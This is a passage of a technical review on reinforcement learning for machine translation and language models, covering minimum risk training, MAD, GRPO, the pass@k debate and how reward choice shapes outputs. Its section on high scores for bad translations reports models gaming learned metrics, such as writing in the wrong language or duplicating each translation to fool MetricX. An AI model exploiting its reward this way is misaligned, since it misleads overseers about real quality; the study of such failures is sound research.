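∇Q(y) = Q(y) × (α × ∇ log P(y | x) − ∇ log Z)

The values of Q always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero. This fixes the second term:

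∇ log Z = α × Σ Q(y′) × ∇ log P(y′ | x)

Substituting both into the gradient of R̃ and collecting terms gives

∇R̃ = α × Σ Q(y) × (r(y) − R̃) × ∇ log P(y | x)

R̃ is the mean reward of the sampled set, weighted by Q, so each translation's contribution depends on how far its reward is above or below that mean. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme published this formula in *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and described minimum risk training as a special case of REINFORCE with a baseline. An intermediate step in their derivation ignores the effect of each translation's probability on the Q values of the others, but the final formula is correct.

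Suppose the model draws "house" and "home", and α is 1. Renormalising their probabilities gives Q values of 0.625 and 0.375, so the mean reward is 0.55. "House" is 0.15 below the mean and "home" is 0.25 above it. With a learning rate of 1, the score of "house" falls by 0.094 and the score of "home" rises by 0.094. The score of "building", which the model did not draw, stays the same, whereas REINFORCE without a baseline would have lowered it with each draw. Choshen and colleagues think this difference is probably why minimum risk training showed only a small peakiness effect in their simulations.

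If every translation receives the same reward, each reward equals the average, so minimum risk training does not change the model, even randomly. The large gains of Shen and colleagues on Chinese–English and of Kiegeland and Kreutzer across domains therefore required different rewards for translations of the same sentence. The formula alone does not prove that these differences had to reflect quality, because arbitrary differences would also change the model.

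### A case where minimum risk training misses the best solution

Choshen and colleagues dispute that minimum risk training is a form of REINFORCE and prove that it does not maximise the expected reward. Its update has the same form as REINFORCE with a baseline, but a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged only if it does not depend on the drawn output. In minimum risk training, both the mean reward R̃ and the weights Q depend on which translations are in the set, so the update can point in a different direction from REINFORCE on average.

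Their proof is an example with three outcomes and a single parameter θ between 0 and 0.5:

| Outcome | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | θ | 1 |
| b | 2θ² | 0 |
| c | 1 − θ − 2θ² | 0.5 |

Raising θ makes the best outcome more likely, but also the worst one. The expected reward is

R(θ) = θ + 0.5 × (1 − θ − 2θ²) = 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ²

It is highest at θ = 0.25, where it equals 0.5625.

Now suppose minimum risk training draws two outcomes at a time, with α equal to 1. If both draws give the same outcome, there is nothing to compare and the gradient is zero. At θ = 0.25, the other cases are:

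| Outcomes drawn | Probability of this pair | Gradient of R̃ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.0625 | −0.889 | −0.056 |
| a and c | 0.3125 | +0.735 | +0.230 |
| b and c | 0.1563 | −0.778 | −0.122 |

The products add up to about +0.05, so training still pushes θ upwards after θ reaches its best value. The average gradient is zero only at about θ = 0.295, and with a small enough learning rate, training converges there from any starting point above zero. Maximising the average of R̃ over all possible samples doesn't solve the problem, because that average has its maximum at about 0.32.

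Minimum risk training loses little expected reward in this example. At θ = 0.295, the expected reward is about 0.5605, which is 0.002 below the maximum. Raising θ from zero to its best value would increase the expected reward by 0.0625, and minimum risk training achieves about 97% of that increase.

Choshen and colleagues note that replacing θ with a suitable function of another parameter could put the point of convergence arbitrarily far from the optimum. If this only describes the same probabilities with a different parameter, the distance between the two parameter values grows but the loss of reward doesn't, because training still stops at the same probabilities, with an expected reward of 0.5605. The loss might be larger with different probabilities or rewards, but the proof does not show how large it is in translation.

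The example also depends on the three outcomes sharing one parameter. If each had its own adjustable score, minimum risk training could never lower the score of the best outcome, because that outcome's reward is never below the mean of a set that contains it. Real networks share parameters between outputs, so the bias can occur in them. Kiegeland and Kreutzer accept that the method is biased but point out that this has not prevented good results. In their experiments, minimum risk training beat every version of REINFORCE, which has the better theoretical guarantee.

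### Comparing translations of the same sentence

A single baseline for all sentences can leave a large constant in each sentence's rewards, because BLEU depends heavily on how difficult the sentence is. Suppose three translations of a difficult sentence score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, three translations of an easy one score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the running average is 0.5. After subtraction, all rewards for the difficult sentence are negative and all those for the easy one are positive. Training then lowers the probability of even the best translation of the difficult sentence and raises that of even the worst translation of the easy one.

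Donato, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation*, designed an algorithm to prevent this. They developed it at DeepMind and named it after the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. It works in four steps:

1. Several copies of the model run in parallel. For each source sentence, a copy draws 12 translations at evenly spaced temperatures, for example from 0.4 to 0.8, and discards duplicates.
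2. The copy scores each translation with BLEU, subtracts the mean score for that sentence and divides by the standard deviation. In the example above, the rewards for both sentences become −1.22, 0 and +1.22.
3. Each translation gets a weight that is highest when its probability is typical of the group.
4. A central model trains on the results. It adjusts the weights because the copies are slightly out of date, and it caps each weight at 2.

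With q for the log-probability of a translation, the weight in the third step is

v = exp(−|q − median of q| / median absolute deviation of q)

Suppose five translations have log-probabilities of −4, −6, −7, −9 and −20, so the median is −7. Their distances from it are 3, 1, 0, 2 and 13, and the median distance is 2. The weights are then 0.22, 0.61, 1, 0.37 and 0.002.

Ignoring very improbable translations makes sense because many of them are garbled. Giving less weight to the most probable one as well is meant to slow down peakiness. Donato and colleagues observed that the greedy translation usually has the highest reward at the start of training. Without the weights, training would mostly reinforce the model's existing first choice.

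One drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that a trivial difference in BLEU can count as much as a large one. If a sentence has only two translations, with scores of 0.50 and 0.51, their rewards become −1 and +1, just as they would with scores of 0.2 and 0.8.

### Results on nine translation tasks

Donato and colleagues tested MAD on nine translation tasks between English and Chinese, German or Pashto. They compared it with minimum risk training, REINFORCE with a running-average baseline, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model. Their version of PPO standardised rewards across a batch of different sentences. The table gives average BLEU scores over the nine tasks, with a beam width of 5 for beam search.

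| Training | Greedy decoding | Gain | Beam search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 25.9 | | 26.9 | |
| REINFORCE | 25.8 | −0.1 | 26.9 | 0.0 |
| PPO | 26.4 | +0.5 | 27.1 | +0.2 |
| Minimum risk training | 26.8 | +0.9 | 27.7 | +0.8 |
| MAD | 27.8 | +1.9 | 28.2 | +1.3 |

MAD had the highest score on all nine tasks with both greedy decoding and beam search. Better decoding alone does not explain its gain, since its greedy translations scored 0.9 points higher on average than the pretrained model's beam search translations. MAD was also much less sensitive to the decoder's settings. Without a correction for length, widening the beam from 5 to 50 lowered the pretrained model's average from 26.3 to 23.5, but MAD's only from 28.1 to 27.7.

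These gains came from training on the same sentences that the models had already seen in pretraining. Kiegeland and Kreutzer had attributed their small in-domain gains to the models having nothing left to learn, but a better algorithm apparently still improved the models. On the German–English news task, which is the closest to the experiment of Choshen and colleagues, MAD gained 1.3 points with greedy decoding and 0.4 with beam search, while REINFORCE lost 1.2 points with both.

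The comparison may be somewhat unfair to REINFORCE, which ran at the temperatures that worked best for PPO. Minimum risk training used only 5 samples per sentence, but Donato and colleagues tried 12 and found no improvement on the development set.

### Which part of the algorithm mattered

To find out why MAD worked, Donato and colleagues removed the sentence-level standardisation and the median-based weights, separately and together. They replaced the sentence-level standardisation with PPO's batch-level standardisation and kept the parallel sampling throughout. The sentence-level standardisation accounted for most of the improvement. The weights added a little more and let the model keep improving for longer.

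They also sampled translations of ten English sentences to compare the two kinds of standardisation. With the batch-level version, whether a translation got a positive or negative reward depended mostly on its source sentence, while with the sentence-level version, every source sentence had some translations with positive rewards and some with negative ones. They argue that the batch-level version makes the model steadily more certain about easy sentences and less certain about difficult ones, until training breaks down.

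PPO and REINFORCE suffered sudden, severe drops in BLEU on every dataset, while minimum risk training and MAD did not. Only the two stable methods compare translations of the same sentence. MAD was also more consistent between runs, and its best and worst random seeds differed by 0.15 BLEU on one Chinese–English task. But sentence-level standardisation may not help every algorithm. When Donato and colleagues tried it in PPO, the preliminary results were mixed. The median-based weights also slowed the loss of variety in the model's samples but didn't stop it.

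Differences in sentence difficulty might help explain why centring the reward failed for Choshen and colleagues. They subtracted one constant from all rewards, which would have left mostly negative rewards on difficult sentences. This is not a full explanation, because Kiegeland and Kreutzer's running average also ignores difficulty and still improved their results. Kiegeland and Kreutzer may have stopped training before the harm outweighed the benefit.

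Donato and colleagues compared six informative rewards. They did not test a constant reward, because their standardisation would reduce it to zero and the model would learn nothing.

MAD applies dropout when it computes the update but not when it samples. Under a constant reward, this mismatch could push the model in a consistent direction if the reward were not centred. Standardisation would also cancel this effect.

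### The same formula in language models

Many developers of language models now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which recent papers credit to Shao and colleagues in 2024. The model produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and a program scores each one, for example by checking the final result of a mathematics problem. Each answer then receives an advantage, which takes the place of the reward in the update. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) gives it as

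Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Without ε, this is the formula that MAD applies to the translations of one sentence. The definition in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) matches MAD's term for term. GRPO has no median-based weights, however, and limits the size of its updates in the same way as PPO.

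If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) describes this as a practical weakness of GRPO, because the model learns nothing from prompts that are much too easy or too hard. The same thing happens when a model's output distribution has become so peaked that its answers hardly differ.

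If the reward is constant, subtracting the average leaves zero for every prompt. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *MDP-GRPO*, also penalise the model for drifting away from a fixed copy. If that copy is the starting model, the penalty has no effect either, because the model never drifts. The constant-reward control that Choshen and colleagues used is therefore uninformative for GRPO, since it would leave the model unchanged whether or not real gains depend on the information in the reward.

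Subtracting the average does not cancel out a random reward. If a coin flip gives each of eight answers a reward of 0 or 1, all eight rewards are the same in only one group out of 128. In every other group, some answers get a positive advantage and others a negative one, so the model changes even though the rewards contain no information about quality.

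## Whether training can promote words the model ranked low

Comparing several sampled translations of the same sentence provides better information about those translations, but none about translations the model never samples. Choshen and colleagues therefore argued that reinforcement learning can correct a translation model only where it is already nearly right. Training might swap the model's first and second choices, but it would not promote a correct word ranked far down.

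### How often a rare word comes up

Suppose the right next word has a probability of 0.001. The table combines the usual 1 to 20 samples per context with 1 to 100 passes over the data, the range Choshen and colleagues give.

| Samples per pass | Passes | Expected draws of the word | Chance of at least one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 20 | 30 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 20 | 100 | 2 | 86% |

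A word with a probability of 0.3 would come up nine times even in the first case. The counts are also high estimates, because they assume the model produces the same partial translation on every pass.

A single draw changes little. At a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of 2 raises the word's probability from 0.001 to about 0.0012.

Even if training followed the exact gradient, without noise, a better token could fall further behind a likelier one. Under REINFORCE, the average change in a token's raw score is η × p × (r − R), where η is the learning rate, p is the token's probability, r is its reward and R is the expected reward. Choshen and colleagues' simulations gave a reward of 2 for the target, 1 for the initial top ten and 0 for the rest. If the target starts at a probability of 0.05, the top token at 0.4, the rest of the top ten together at 0.25 and the remaining vocabulary at 0.3, the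 expected reward is 0.75. With a learning rate of 0.1, the top token's score then rises by 0.010 per step on average and the target's by only 0.006.

Supervised training raises the reference token's score by η × (1 − p), which is close to η even for a token the model ranked very low. At p = 0.001, this increase is about a thousand times the average increase from REINFORCE when the token's reward is 1 above the expected reward.

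### Ranks before and after training

The simulations fit this arithmetic. Within 100,000 steps, the target became the top token only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. Minimum risk training, with 20 samples per step for 50,000 steps, also promoted the target from second place but struggled to do so from third or below. But that run may have been too short. The gradient of minimum risk training is proportional to the sharpness setting α, which was 0.005, so the updates were very small unless the researchers used a higher learning rate to compensate.

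Choshen and colleagues' translation model ranked the wrong token first in about a third of contexts, and in about half of these the reference token was not among the top three. If the simulations are a good guide, reinforcement learning had little chance of correcting those contexts, about a sixth of the total.

After training with the BLEU reward, more reference tokens ranked first and fewer ranked second, with little consistent change in the rest of the top ten. Some reference tokens may have risen from below rank 1,000 to between 10 and 1,000, but tokens in that range have too little probability to affect the output. Training with the constant reward produced a similar pattern, so even the moves into first place are not clear evidence that the model learned from BLEU.

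The other sixth of contexts, where the reference token ranked second or third, still left plenty of room for improvement. The count also treats the reference token as the only correct one. If the reference has "begin" and the model prefers "start", "begin" may rank fifth even though the translation is correct.

### Higher temperature and a baseline

In their in-domain experiment, Kiegeland and Kreutzer counted how many reference tokens held each rank before and after training. Sampling at a temperature above 1 moved more of these tokens out of the lowest rank, as did subtracting a baseline from the reward. They concluded that low-ranked tokens can rise and that nothing in principle prevents policy gradient methods from promoting them.

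But a token that leaves the lowest rank affects the translation only if it gets close to the top, and the higher temperature does not seem to have moved tokens that far. At a temperature of 1.2, the average probability of the reference tokens rose by 0.060, compared with 0.076 at a temperature of 1. The BLEU score with beam search was also slightly lower. The baseline raised the reference tokens' average probability by 0.083 and gave a better BLEU score, so its effect on the ranks is more likely to have been useful.

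Minimum risk training produced a large gain with greedy decoding in the cross-domain experiment, so it must have changed the top token in many contexts. But Kiegeland and Kreutzer charted the ranks only for the in-domain experiment, so the new top tokens could have been ranked second or much lower before training.

### A vocabulary of 1,000 tokens

Yehudai and colleagues tested whether vocabulary size was the main obstacle by training one set of systems with English vocabularies of 17,000 to 31,000 tokens and another with only 1,000, so that most words were split into several short pieces. They then fine-tuned both sets with minimum risk training, using eight beam search candidates per sentence.

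| Translation into English from | Large vocabulary, before | After | Gain | 1,000 tokens, before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 25.07 | 25.67 | +0.60 | 21.83 | 23.23 | +1.40 |
| Czech | 15.16 | 15.33 | +0.17 | 13.79 | 14.62 | +0.83 |
| Russian | 16.67 | 16.90 | +0.23 | 14.63 | 15.73 | +1.10 |
| Turkish | 12.76 | 12.98 | +0.22 | 10.37 | 11.96 | +1.59 |

The small-vocabulary systems gained more in every language, but even after reinforcement learning they scored lower than the large-vocabulary systems had before it, so they are useful mainly as an experiment.

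The share of reference tokens ranked first rose more than twice as much with the small vocabulary as with the large one. The share fell at 83 of the first hundred ranks with the small vocabulary and at only 2 with the large one, so tokens apparently moved up from much lower positions. However, a hundred ranks cover a tenth of the small vocabulary and less than 1% of the large one.

It is hard to credit the reward with these moves because Yehudai and colleagues gave 30% of the weight to a supervised loss, which raises the reference token's probability whatever its rank. They write that the small-vocabulary system also gained more with reinforcement learning alone, but they give no scores, and they label that run with a weight of 1, which in their formula means supervised training alone.

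An earlier experiment suggests that the number of tokens the model chooses from matters less than they thought. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka (2018), in *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Sentence Generation by Vocabulary Prediction*, predicted up to 1,000 relevant words for each source sentence and removed all others from the model's choices. This made reinforcement learning up to 2.7 times faster but hardly changed the average gain across four translation datasets, which was 0.79 BLEU with the reduced vocabulary and 0.77 with the full one.

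The words Hashimoto and Tsuruoka removed probably had very low probabilities, so the model would rarely have sampled them. A fixed vocabulary of 1,000 tokens instead splits a rare word into common pieces, each of which the model may sample fairly often. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka also warned that long pretraining can make the distributions sharp enough to hinder exploration.

### Raising words the model did not draw

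Yehudai and colleagues' other approach lets a reward for one word also raise the scores of similar words. The last layer of a translation model stores a vector for each token, and the token's raw score measures how well this vector matches the network's current internal state. If "luckily" and "fortunately" have nearly the same vector, changing the internal state to favour one also favours the other. Freezing the vectors during training stops them from drifting apart.

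They first tested the idea on a simulated task with ten actions, each copied 400 times. Learning was faster when all copies of an action started with the same vector, even though the vectors didn't indicate which actions earned a reward. Freezing these vectors made learning even faster, while freezing random vectors prevented the network from learning the task.

For translation, Yehudai and colleagues took the vectors from BERT, a language model trained on much more text. Reinforcement learning raised the average BLEU score over the four languages by 0.22 with ordinary vectors, from 17.0 to 17.2, and by 0.65 with frozen BERT vectors, from 18.1 to 18.7. They report an advantage of 1.5 points over ordinary reinforcement learning, but about 1.1 of those points were present before reinforcement learning began. With the BERT vectors, more reference tokens also rose to first place, including some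 that had ranked below second, although the training again included the supervised loss.

Two professional translators rated 100 translations per language for how well they conveyed the meaning of the reference. The complete system scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning in all four languages, and the difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence that the translations were better, but the BERT vectors alone could account for much of the improvement.

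### Whether language models learn to solve new problems

The same dispute resumed in 2025 over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which language models learn mathematics and programming from automatically checked answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the trained models could solve problems that the original, or base, model could not, even with many attempts.

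Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

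| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After training, the model was much more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but it solved fewer problems than before when given 256 attempts. In another comparison, on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the base model could solve 23 and the trained model could solve 19, all of which the base model could also solve. On a set of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model could not solve.

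Yue and colleagues read some of the correct answers to the hardest problems and found mostly valid reasoning, so lucky guesses do not explain the base model's results. Lost variety explains only part of the trained model's decline. When they raised its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it did slightly better at large k but still did worse than the base model.

They give an explanation that closely resembles that of Choshen and colleagues. The number of possible outputs is enormous, training depends on samples from the pretrained model, and samples that differ greatly from the model's typical outputs are usually wrong. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems the trained model could solve. Like supervised training in translation, distillation can raise the probability of outputs that the model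 would almost never sample.

The decline did not appear in all of their results. On an easier set of 500 problems, all six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared scored between 96.4 and 97.4 at 256 attempts, slightly above the base model's 96.2.

### Problems gained and problems lost

Later experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities while removing some it already had. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during normal training, but the model also lost the ability to solve a growing number of problems it could solve before.

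Chance could account for some of these changes. A problem with a success rate of 0.001 has a 77% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts, and a 23% chance of being solved in the next 256 without any training. Another experiment in the same paper is more convincing because it compares totals. Training only on problems with no correct answer among eight samples raised pass@256 above the base model's score on two benchmarks, while training on easier problems could lower it.

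*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also found that learning hard problems can expand what a model is able to solve but make it forget easier problems. Where there is little forgetting, as on tasks outside the training domain, the model can gain more than it loses. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the problems most at risk are those the base model solves only occasionally. Its remedy keeps the model close to its original distribution on these problems and sharpens it only where correct answers are already common.

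*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) instead changes the reward. It reports that GRPO rarely reinforced correct but improbable answers, even though nothing in GRPO's objective favours probable ones. The proposed reward is up to a quarter lower for correct answers to which the model already assigns high probability.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures. On programming puzzles and simulations of bouncing balls, models made almost no progress for a long time and then suddenly began to succeed. But the factor p in the REINFORCE update would also produce a sudden rise, because training hardly ever reinforces a successful approach while it is rare, and each success makes the next one more likely. The models may therefore have amplified something they could already do very occasionally. The distinction between discovery and amplification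 has little practical importance if the original success rate was too low for anyone to have found the solution by sampling.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) concludes that training improved behaviour by changing the final output distribution, without reshaping the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. This is evidence about one kind of representation, and a change in the output distribution can still have large effects.

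### Large gains from small changes in rank

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the translation researchers' rank comparison on language models. It used a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters and two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning, one with DAPO and the other with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe. At each position in the trained models' solutions to competition problems, the study compared the next-token probabilities before and after training.

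The base and trained models' distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Where they clearly differed, the trained model's top token had usually been among the base model's top three, in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. These figures closely match what Choshen and colleagues had predicted for translation.

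The improvement in accuracy was nevertheless large. Meng and colleagues let the base model write solutions but had the trained model choose the token wherever the two differed clearly. With SimpleRL, changing about 38 tokens per solution, fewer than 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%. With DAPO, changing about 280 tokens, or 8% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to 44%. Replacing a similarly small share of the trained models' tokens with the base model's choices removed the gains.

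Rare promotions from low ranks may also have contributed, since they were more common in DAPO, the stronger of the two models. But many small changes in rank can add up to a solution that the base model would almost never write. If a solution depends on 38 choices and the base model gives each a probability of 0.3, the probability that it makes all 38 is about 10⁻²⁰. The base model may still reach the correct answer in another way. Because pass@k counts any correct answer, a base model can match a trained one at large k without producing the same solutions.

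## Whether different rewards produce different translations

Counting how many words changed rank measures how much training changed a model, but not whether the reward caused the change. A more direct test is to train the same model several times with different rewards. If training only makes the model's most likely outputs even more likely, changing the reward should make little difference. If the model learns from the reward, each version should score best on the metric used as its reward. This test also works for MAD and GRPO, where a constant reward would have no effect.

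Comparing rewards is informative only if they rank translations differently. Suppose three translations of a sentence score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on one metric, and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on another. After standardisation, both sets of scores become −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so the updates are identical. A third metric that scores them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 reverses the signs. Two rewards can therefore produce similar models because they rank translations similarly.

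### Seven rewards for one translation model

Donato and colleagues ran this test with MAD on German–English talks. They used six metrics as rewards, first separately and then averaged. BLEU, GLEU, chrF and token F1 measure overlap with the reference translation. A lower translation edit rate (TER) is better, so training used its negative. BLEURT is a neural network trained on human ratings to score translations.

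| Reward | BLEU | Token F1 | TER | chrF | GLEU | BLEURT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 32.1 | 55.9 | 50.0 | 55.5 | 30.0 | 58.6 | 30.3 |
| Token F1 | 31.9 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 55.5 | 30.4 | 59.5 | 30.8 |
| TER | 32.2 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 55.8 | 30.0 | 59.2 | 30.8 |
| chrF | 32.0 | 56.0 | 49.7 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 59.0 | 30.6 |
| GLEU | 32.2 | 57.0 | 49.1 | 55.7 | 30.5 | 59.5 | 31.0 |
| BLEURT | 29.5 | 54.8 | 52.0 | 54.9 | 28.4 | 62.3 | 29.6 |
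| Average | 32.2 | 56.8 | 49.0 | 56.0 | 30.4 | 59.9 | 31.1 |

Six of the seven models have the best score on the metric used as their reward. The exception is the BLEU model, which three others beat by 0.1 BLEU points. If the reward made no difference, every order of the labels in the first column would be equally likely, and only 4 of the 5,040 possible orders would match this well.

However, model selection could explain part of the pattern. For each reward, Donato and colleagues kept the version of the model that scored best on the same metric in validation, which would favour that metric even if training had changed the model at random. Many of the differences among the overlap metrics are small enough for this to matter. On GLEU, for example, the model trained on GLEU beats the one trained on token F1 by only 0.1 points.

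Selection is a much less likely explanation for the BLEURT model, which scored at least 2.4 points higher on BLEURT and at least 2.4 points lower on BLEU than any other model. The pretrained model had a BLEU score of 30.1 with greedy decoding, which the reward comparison also appears to use. Training on BLEU therefore raised the BLEU score by 2.0 points, while training on BLEURT lowered it by 0.6, so this kind of training does not always raise BLEU.

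These results also weaken one piece of evidence from Choshen and colleagues, who found that several unnamed rewards gave almost the same BLEU score. In the later experiment, five overlap metrics used as rewards also gave nearly the same BLEU score, between 31.9 and 32.2, although the models differed on other metrics. If the unnamed rewards were also overlap metrics, their similar BLEU scores are little evidence of whether the reward mattered. The constant-reward result does not have this problem, because a constant reward does not rank translations.

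Training on TER raised BLEU as much as training on any other reward did, whereas Shen and colleagues had found no BLEU gain from their edit-based reward. The two experiments used different training methods, starting models and language pairs, and any of these could explain the different results.

### BLEU and a learned metric in language models

Experiments with large language models have since produced much bigger differences. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on 13,130 examples of translation between English and Chinese. They compared BLEU, COMETKiwi and their sum as rewards. COMETKiwi, a neural network trained on human ratings, scores a translation using the source sentence but no reference. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. It includes XCOMET, a learned metric that does use the reference and was not part of any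 reward.

| Reward | BLEU, into English | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | BLEU, into Chinese | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Both | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

For translation into Chinese, the BLEU reward raised BLEU by 9.0 points and the COMETKiwi reward lowered it by 8.1, although the two models started from the same weights and trained on the same sentences. For translation into English, each reward lowered the other metric. Sharpening that does not depend on the reward cannot move the same model in opposite directions. Feng and colleagues also describe the translations as more literal under BLEU and freer under COMETKiwi.

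However, the model trained on the combined reward got slightly higher BLEU scores in both directions than the model trained on BLEU alone, and at 3 billion parameters it led by 1.0 and 2.6 points. This may be because BLEU is a rough measure for single sentences. When all the sampled translations share few word sequences with the reference, COMETKiwi scores can still separate the better ones from the worse ones. A reward can therefore matter even if the model trained on it does not score highest on that metric.

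The smaller model also improved in ways that did not depend on the choice of metric. For translation into Chinese, its BLEU score rose from 15.90 to 33.70 with the BLEU reward and to 24.32 with the COMETKiwi reward. All three rewards penalized answers that did not put the reasoning and the translation between the required tags. Learning this format may account for some of the shared gain. A run that rewarded only the format would have shown how much.

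Two papers from 2026 report similar effects. According to *Translation with Thought* (2026), training only on a learned metric made BLEU fall rapidly, as the model produced vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. Adding BLEU to the reward made both metrics rise together. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) compared rewards for Tibetan–Chinese translation with the same model, data and settings. The outputs were then scored for semantic similarity, on a scale where higher is better:

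| Reward | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity and correct language | 0.716 |
| BLEU and correct language | 0.638 |
| BLEU, embedding similarity and correct language | 0.618 |
| BLEU and embedding similarity | 0.231 |

The paper concludes that the gain depends on how the reward is defined and does not come from reinforcement learning alone. The top result partly reflects the choice of metric, because the winning reward and the evaluation both score similarity. The last two rows are stronger evidence because they differ only in whether the reward checked the output language. Without that check, the score fell by almost two thirds.

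### High scores for bad translations

The clearest evidence that a reward can steer a model comes from training that went wrong. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX, a language model that translates among about 100 languages. Their first reward was MetricX, a learned metric that, like COMETKiwi, can score a translation without a reference. MetricX does not reliably detect when a translation is in the wrong language, so they then added a language check. Finally, they added a score for how well the words of the source and the translation match up. The last column gives spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits text the same way for every language, averaged over 1,414 language directions.

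| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.67% | 83.0 | 17.3 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 2.4 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 13.0 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4.44% | 65.2 | 19.5 |

When MetricX was the only reward, the model wrote in the wrong language more than 90% of the time, up from less than 8% before training. Sharpening usually makes uncommon behaviour rarer. Even if the original errors were concentrated in a few language pairs, sharpening could not have spread them to nearly all the others. Adding a language check brought the rate down to 4%, so the MetricX reward must have favoured these outputs or at least failed to penalise them.

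The second reward fixed the language but made the translations too long. They averaged 79.1 tokens, compared with 62.0 for the human references. XCOMET rose, while spBLEU fell below its starting value. The word-matching score, which penalises both missing and extra words, brought the length close to that of the references and raised spBLEU above its starting value.

In a preliminary experiment, a much smaller Qwen2.5 model learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can also take a reference, which is added after the translation, and it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first perfectly. Larger models did not do this. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) had already used minimum risk training to analyse automatic metrics. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work had observed several of the faults they found.

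BLEURT caused a similar failure in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*. Attia and Fikri (2026) trained NLLB-200, a translation system that covers 200 languages, to translate English sentences into another language and back. The reward measured how closely the result matched the original. When BLEURT measured the match for Central Aymara, a language of the Andes, the reward rose quickly while the quality of the Aymara translations collapsed.

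Rewards based on overlap did not have this effect. Averaged over several combinations of language and model size, the chrF++ reward, which compares both characters and words, improved translations by 2.47 chrF++ points, the BLEU reward by 1.60, and a combination of the two by 2.41. Measuring the gains in chrF++ does not necessarily favour the chrF++ reward, because the reward compared English with English, while the evaluation compared translations into the other language with human references. Attia and Fikri suggest that chrF++ is more informative than BLEU when a weak system rarely matches whole word sequences.

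### Gains on measures outside the reward

These failures show that the reward can change what a model writes, but a better score on the rewarded metric, or on a related one, does not establish that the translations improved. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studied systems tuned and evaluated with the same or related metrics. The tuning consisted of filtering training data or choosing among translations during decoding. In these settings, it strongly distorted scores for individual translations, even on metrics that had not been optimised directly.

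The XCOMET gains in *MT-R1-Zero* are hard to interpret. Training with the COMETKiwi reward raised XCOMET by 9.5 points for translation into Chinese, while BLEU fell by 8.1. The translations may have become freer and better, or they may have acquired features that COMETKiwi and XCOMET both overrate. Both metrics were trained on human ratings, so they could make the same errors.

In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) applied GRPO to NLLB-200, which has separate networks for reading and writing, like the translation systems in the original dispute. Their reward was the average of COMETKiwi and LaBSE, which compares the meaning of sentences across languages. Training used about 1,000 English sentences and no human translations. They evaluated the system with chrF++, a more independent measure because it compares the output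 with human references that the reward never used.

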